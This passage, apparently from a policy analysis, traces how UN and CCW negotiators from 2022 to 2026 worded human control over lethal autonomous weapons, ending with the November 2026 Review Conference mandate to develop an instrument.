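Supporters of these proposals competed to have them included in reports that the experts could adopt only by consensus. The conclusions in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) do not mention human control. They confirm that the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must obey the law, and they list the options that delegations had discussed, from a treaty to no new legal measures. The list describes the two-tier approach as one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL", which ties it to existing law rather than to a standard of human control.

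The group referred to control again in its May 2023 report, confirming, as the ICRC quotes it, that control over autonomous weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". This wording omits "meaningful" and "human", and it presents control as a way to comply with existing rules, not as an additional rule. The group also supported training for operators and limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. The second tier would contain conditions on use of this kind.

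The ICRC (2023) saw the report as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits that states could base new rules on, provided they made them more specific. But Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, wrote that the talks had brought states no closer to prohibiting or restricting the weapons. Both judgements are reasonable, because the report moved towards the content of a treaty without giving any of it legal force.

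The ICRC later advised that the need for control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text did not list "human control" as a requirement. This fits the ICRC's own approach, which would secure control mainly through limits on targets, area and time. Some governments still wanted a general formula. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), a group of delegations welcomed growing agreement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase from the experts' rolling text, is a key principle.

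### Resolutions in New York and a statement on nuclear weapons

Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a decision. Austria and others' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), a draft resolution with 27 sponsors, went to the Assembly's disarmament committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) gives the committee's vote in November 2023 as 164 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

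The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the weapons, including on the disputed role of humans in the use of force, but it did not choose a standard for that role. The United States cited the 2023 draft articles and its own directive in its reply.

In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and this led to informal consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a third resolution, which Schwarz and Dorsey quote as drawing attention to the "serious challenges and concerns" that the weapons raise. The large majorities are evidence that most governments want to keep working on the problem, but only weak evidence that they support any particular version of human control, since a state could vote for all three resolutions and still reject every draft in the table.

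Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the Assembly. In October 2023 he and the president of the ICRC called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026, and he repeated the deadline in May 2025. Wolf (2025) quotes him as saying that international law should ban machines with the power to take lives "without human control". He uses human control to define the ban but omits the word "meaningful", so Article 36's objection to the British pledge of 2013 applies here too.

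The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, used similar words about a much narrower matter when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it placed no limit on conventional weapons that select their own targets. It was easier to agree on than a rule for such weapons, because a government has strong reasons to keep a nuclear launch in the hands of its leaders, whereas an army may gain an advantage by letting a munition strike without waiting for an operator. The statement is also clearer about what people must control, because it concerns a single decision. But it does not cover the information behind that decision, so a president could personally order a launch in response to a false alarm from warning software.

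## What the Geneva text of 2024 to 2026 says about human judgement and control

The "rolling text" was the Geneva experts' running draft of elements for a possible instrument on LAWS. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew it from governments' proposals and revised it as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates one version to 26 November 2024. According to Digital Watch, that version would have prohibited LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By September 2026, when the experts adopted their final report, they had replaced that prohibition with a weaker statement that people need control and judgement to comply with the law.

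### From a prohibition to a means of compliance

"Context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful" as a compromise. Governments could agree that people must have some control and let the amount depend on the circumstances, but they had not agreed when people must exercise it. In March 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target by itself. He also asked which factors should determine the amount and timing of control. Article 36 and the ICRC are also divided over the timing of human judgement.

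The prohibitions in the 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered LAWS that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, and any use of LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A lack of human control was no longer a reason to prohibit a weapon. A separate clause stated that human control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through five measures.

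The later wording changes what a critic has to prove. If an army released a munition that nobody could supervise or recall, the lack of appropriate control would itself have been a breach under the November 2024 wording. Under the December 2025 wording, the army could reply that the munition's effects were predictable, that it struck only lawful targets, and that "should" is a recommendation. The critic would then have to show that the attack broke some other rule.

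The chair issued another version in June 2026 and turned it into a draft final report, which UNODA lists as circulated on 7 July. By then the text apparently no longer included the adjective "context-appropriate". During the last session China asked the group to return to the original sentence, which, as China recited it, said that "human judgment and control" are needed to uphold compliance with international law. The idea behind "context-appropriate" remained in a paragraph the chair suggested in August on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

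After the experts adopted their report, the chair summarised it for the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to a machine-made transcript of that meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. He did not use the term "context-appropriate", but he mentioned that the report specifies how people exercise this control and which measures help them do so.

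### Which weapons the text covers

The clause on human control applies only to weapons that meet the text's characterisation of LAWS. The December 2025 version characterised LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The chair had restored the word "identify" in that version, and Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that this worried some participants.

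The extra word could narrow the category, because a weapon then has to perform three tasks by itself instead of two. If intelligence staff identify ten rocket launchers and a munition chooses which of them to strike, the munition selects and engages its target, but an army could argue that people identified it. The December text partly addressed this problem by adding that a weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets. A munition that searches for one model of tank is therefore covered, even though a person wrote the target profile.

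The July draft also excluded weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets that people had chosen, in order to leave out "fire and forget" munitions. Machine-made transcripts of the last session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), show that this exclusion was contentious. Ireland saw it as a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

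A column of lorries travelling at 40 kilometres an hour illustrates why the Irish objection matters. The column moves about 1.3 kilometres in the two minutes a missile might need to reach it. A loitering munition that arrives two hours later may have to find the column again anywhere within 80 kilometres, among other lorries the operator never saw. A person chose the group in both cases, but in the second the software does much of the recognising.

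Bangladesh, Panama and others preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", which Bangladesh feared would let a weapon pick its own targets within a category. The chair kept "a specific group of targets" but put an interpretation on record on 4 September. Under this interpretation, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that decides which objects within a class to attack remains a LAWS. The American directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same way.

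The chair also explained the words "is capable of", which by then applied to the whole characterisation. A weapon counts if it can do what the characterisation describes, whatever its designers intended and whatever its main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. Without this rule, a manufacturer could sell a drone as a remotely piloted aircraft, add a mode in which it finds and attacks vehicles by itself, and say that it was not designed as an autonomous weapon. The same reasoning brings in a ship's gun with an automatic mode that the crew usually leaves off, so the category is wide, though the obligations attached to it are mild.

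Defining weapons by their capability also helped with the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how the chair tried several ways of saying that a weapon remains a LAWS even when its use kills no one, at the session of September 2025. A year later, South Korea wanted to add a reference to lethal force. New Zealand warned that the group would then have to state that "lethal" describes what the weapon can do, since a particular strike may only destroy an object. In a statement of 4 September, the chair agreed with New Zealand. If "lethal" had described the result of each strike, a munition that destroyed an empty radar station could have fallen outside the rules because nobody died.

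### The five measures of December 2025

The December text introduces its measures with "inter alia", so states can add others. The first measure places LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control, in words similar to those of the 2019 guiding principles. It adds that a human must assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions, and give due regard to ethical considerations. For example, an officer using a munition designed to attack tanks would have to consider what it might mistake for one. The measure does not say when the assessment must be made, so an army could try to rely on one made long before the attack.

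The second measure is closest to the ICRC's approach. It requires the people responsible for using a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The measure gives no figures for these limits, so a commander who allowed a drone two strikes in 20 minutes over five square kilometres would comply, and one who allowed 50 strikes in a week over a province could at least claim to have set limits.

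Under the third measure, a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would stop a drone from enlarging its own search area, as campaigners had asked. Governments would still have to decide which changes count as significant. An extra 50 kilometres or a new type of target surely would, but an extra 50 metres to avoid a storm probably wouldn't.

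The fourth measure is that States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" allows a munition without a radio link to comply. At the industrial estate in the earlier example, a munition set to destroy itself at three o'clock would meet this measure, although it would have struck the launcher beside the sheltering families at two.

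The last measure confines LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" to reduce harm to civilians. The usual legal term is "military objectives", which can include a hotel where soldiers are staying. The ICRC reads the clause as restricting LAWS to military objectives by nature. This reading is sensible, but a government that wanted to attack the hotel could dispute it.

By July 2026 the chair had dropped the restriction on targets, reducing the five measures to four. Limits on area remained under the second measure. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the other four measures and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The ICRC wanted the target restriction restored, along with a ban on LAWS that target people.

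### Why the order of the words mattered

In August the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The word "human" describes both nouns in the original but only judgement in the suggested version.

According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel supported the reversal because it feared that the old formula suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate. Britain's reason was that armed forces control weapons partly through technical and organisational means, so control need not be a human act at every point, though a human must make the judgements that the law requires. Pakistan replied that people take every measure of control, whether they limit an area or set a target profile, and that the new wording might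 imply that a machine could control itself.

Norway was also sceptical, but was willing to accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance. Greece and Denmark also preferred the original order but could accept the change. China wanted to restore the original order and called human control the core of the provision. It agreed with the campaigners on this point, but differed from them in proposing to remove the limits on duration and area.

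The more important dispute was about the next sentence, in which the chair proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Norway objected that this wording could allow a judgement made before activation to suffice in every case. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which may require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a commander could satisfy the clause by making an honest determination, even with no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

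Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. At the industrial estate, the commander could have met the requirement in the chair's sentence at noon, with good reason to expect no civilians. Ireland's wording would also have required that someone be able to act on a changed judgement after the families arrived at one o'clock. Norway's version explicitly mentioned reassessment.

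Singapore thought that this would be impossible for air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack, and that an autonomous weapon may still be able to abort by itself after that point. These are good objections to a duty of constant intervention, but Norway answered that it wanted people to be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires them to make one, not to intervene constantly. An interceptor that flies for six seconds leaves no time for a second judgement, but a munition that searches for three hours does, so a rule could treat the two differently without naming either weapon.

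The ICRC told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It presented this as a consequence of existing rules, not as a new standard. It also thought the measures were already so general that weakening them further would make them meaningless.

Israel, South Korea, Canada and the United States regarded the measures as tools states may choose from. Israel wanted to add "where appropriate" to the chair's opening sentence. Bangladesh, Egypt, Pakistan and the ICRC wanted the measures to be obligatory, or at least not described as optional. Norway praised the chair's sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity kept the talks going, but an officer reading the sentence still cannot tell whether compliance is a duty.

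Several delegations also disagreed over the number of engagements, which the chair had cut from the second measure, saying that "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the cut, but Nigeria, Norway, the ICRC, Ireland, Portugal and Egypt wanted the phrase back. Norway argued that an army can set a number of strikes after which the weapon needs a new authorisation. A drone with ten munitions and a limit of two strikes would need a person to authorise it five times to fire them all. With a limit only on area and time, it could fire all ten on one authorisation.

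### The final week's deletions

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. The United Nations transcript records his reasons for each change. He removed paragraph 34 of the July draft, which would have restricted the manufacture and transfer of LAWS incapable of lawful use. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil accepted the removal with regret. Switzerland called the draft a minimum and a possible compromise, and warned against weakening it further.

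The chair also split the first measure in two, probably to separate the chain of command from the disputed part about legal and ethical assessment. Israel and China had both asked him to shorten it. He then moved the paragraphs on human control to informal talks that evening.

The experts finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but the report's official adoption date is Friday 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch found that the adopted version no longer included references to design and development, references to international law beyond IHL, the mention of ethical considerations, or the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

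| Measure in December 2025 | Draft of July 2026 | Final week, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal duties and regard for ethics | Kept | Divided in two on 3 September; the adopted report omits ethics |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, through limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Kept | The chair proposed omitting the number of engagements; several delegations objected |
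| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Kept | Still in the text on 4 September; the previous day's draft used "material" for the degree of change |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction and similar mechanisms | Kept | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Target restriction dropped; limits on area kept under the second measure | The ICRC asked for the target restriction again |

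Dropping "design and development" makes it easier to build a weapon first and consider control later. Under the December text, states were to take all the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use. Critics could have cited that wording against an army that bought a munition with no means of deactivation, even before any war. If the elements address only use, critics have no such basis until someone launches the munition.

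The requirements of predictability and reliability had more support than their removal suggests. The ICRC had called them essential to meaningful human control, and on 3 September the chair had tried to save them by clarifying the terms. His later summary includes only the requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea, but a weapon can be understood without being reliable, as when a commander knows that a munition misidentifies one vehicle in ten.

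The change in the applicable law may be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests. The organization describes the adopted text as limited to IHL, while the chair spoke of international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had proposed that phrase, and Norway thought it could include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. On either reading, the text does not cover police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime.

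Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but did not name the delegations. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, from Reuters, reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. Some of the cuts had wider support, as Israel had already argued in the formal debate for removing the ethical assessment and confining the text to IHL. The final negotiations were informal, so it is hard to say which delegation insisted on which deletion.

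### Türkiye's interpretation

Before the report's adoption, Türkiye asked the chair to record how it understood the text. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations and did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

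Türkiye applied the same reasoning to the word "must", which it read as reflecting only the obligations each state already had. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not accept that the formulations had become customary law binding on everyone. It also read the measure on mission parameters, by then in paragraph 36, as permitting autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand, including for self-protection and navigation. It repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

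The statement expresses one government's understanding and cannot change the text for the others. It is also closer to the ICRC's position than it appears, because the government and the ICRC both say that the clause on control adds nothing to existing law. They disagree about how much existing law requires, and a clause that people need control "to uphold compliance" with that law is compatible with both views. A supporter of a stricter standard would have to convince states that IHL already requires it, or persuade them to write a rule that does not depend on IHL.

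Russia took a similar position at the preparatory committee. It welcomed the report but repeated that states should choose their own methods of control, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia and Austria could therefore both endorse the report, although Austria wanted it to be the basis for negotiating a protocol.

### The push for a negotiating mandate

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for negotiations was growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 are about 55% of the 128 parties, which would be enough for the majority that Article 8 mentions for convening a conference on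 a new protocol, but not for the consensus by which the parties decide in practice.

In October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved another resolution. The ICRC, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Support had therefore held steady since 2023, when 164 states voted in favour. The 163 states were also more than twice the number that had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

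Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the Review Conference for formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict LAWS (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

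### What the Review Conference decided

The conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, describes Russia as the main opponent. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction from the first day and said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept.

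The same report describes European states, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, but it lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some states were evidently open to a protocol while arguing for something weaker, so the number of committed supporters is uncertain.

Delegations compromised on the verb in the mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop". Antena 3 gives "elaborate by consensus", and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also used "elaborate". Both verbs probably come from the French *élaborer*, which can mean either, since RTS broadcasts in French.

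The mandate gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The decision itself does not restrict any weapon. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, describes the aim as a possible accord by 2028.

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that it missed the Secretary-General's deadline for a treaty. She said a treaty was still possible. The conference president emphasised that after more than ten years of discussion the parties had agreed to begin work on an international instrument. This point has some merit, since the experts' new mandate is for the instrument itself, while the previous one was only for "elements".

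The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Human Rights Watch complained that the mandate did not establish the steps needed to adopt new rules. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the disputes from the experts' final week. The new mandate is somewhat stronger than a mandate to deliberate, but the governments that would not accept "negotiate" can still veto the instrument's content and legal form.

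Even if the experts recommended a protocol and the parties adopted it in November 2028, it could enter into force in May 2029 at the earliest, and then only if twenty states consented immediately.
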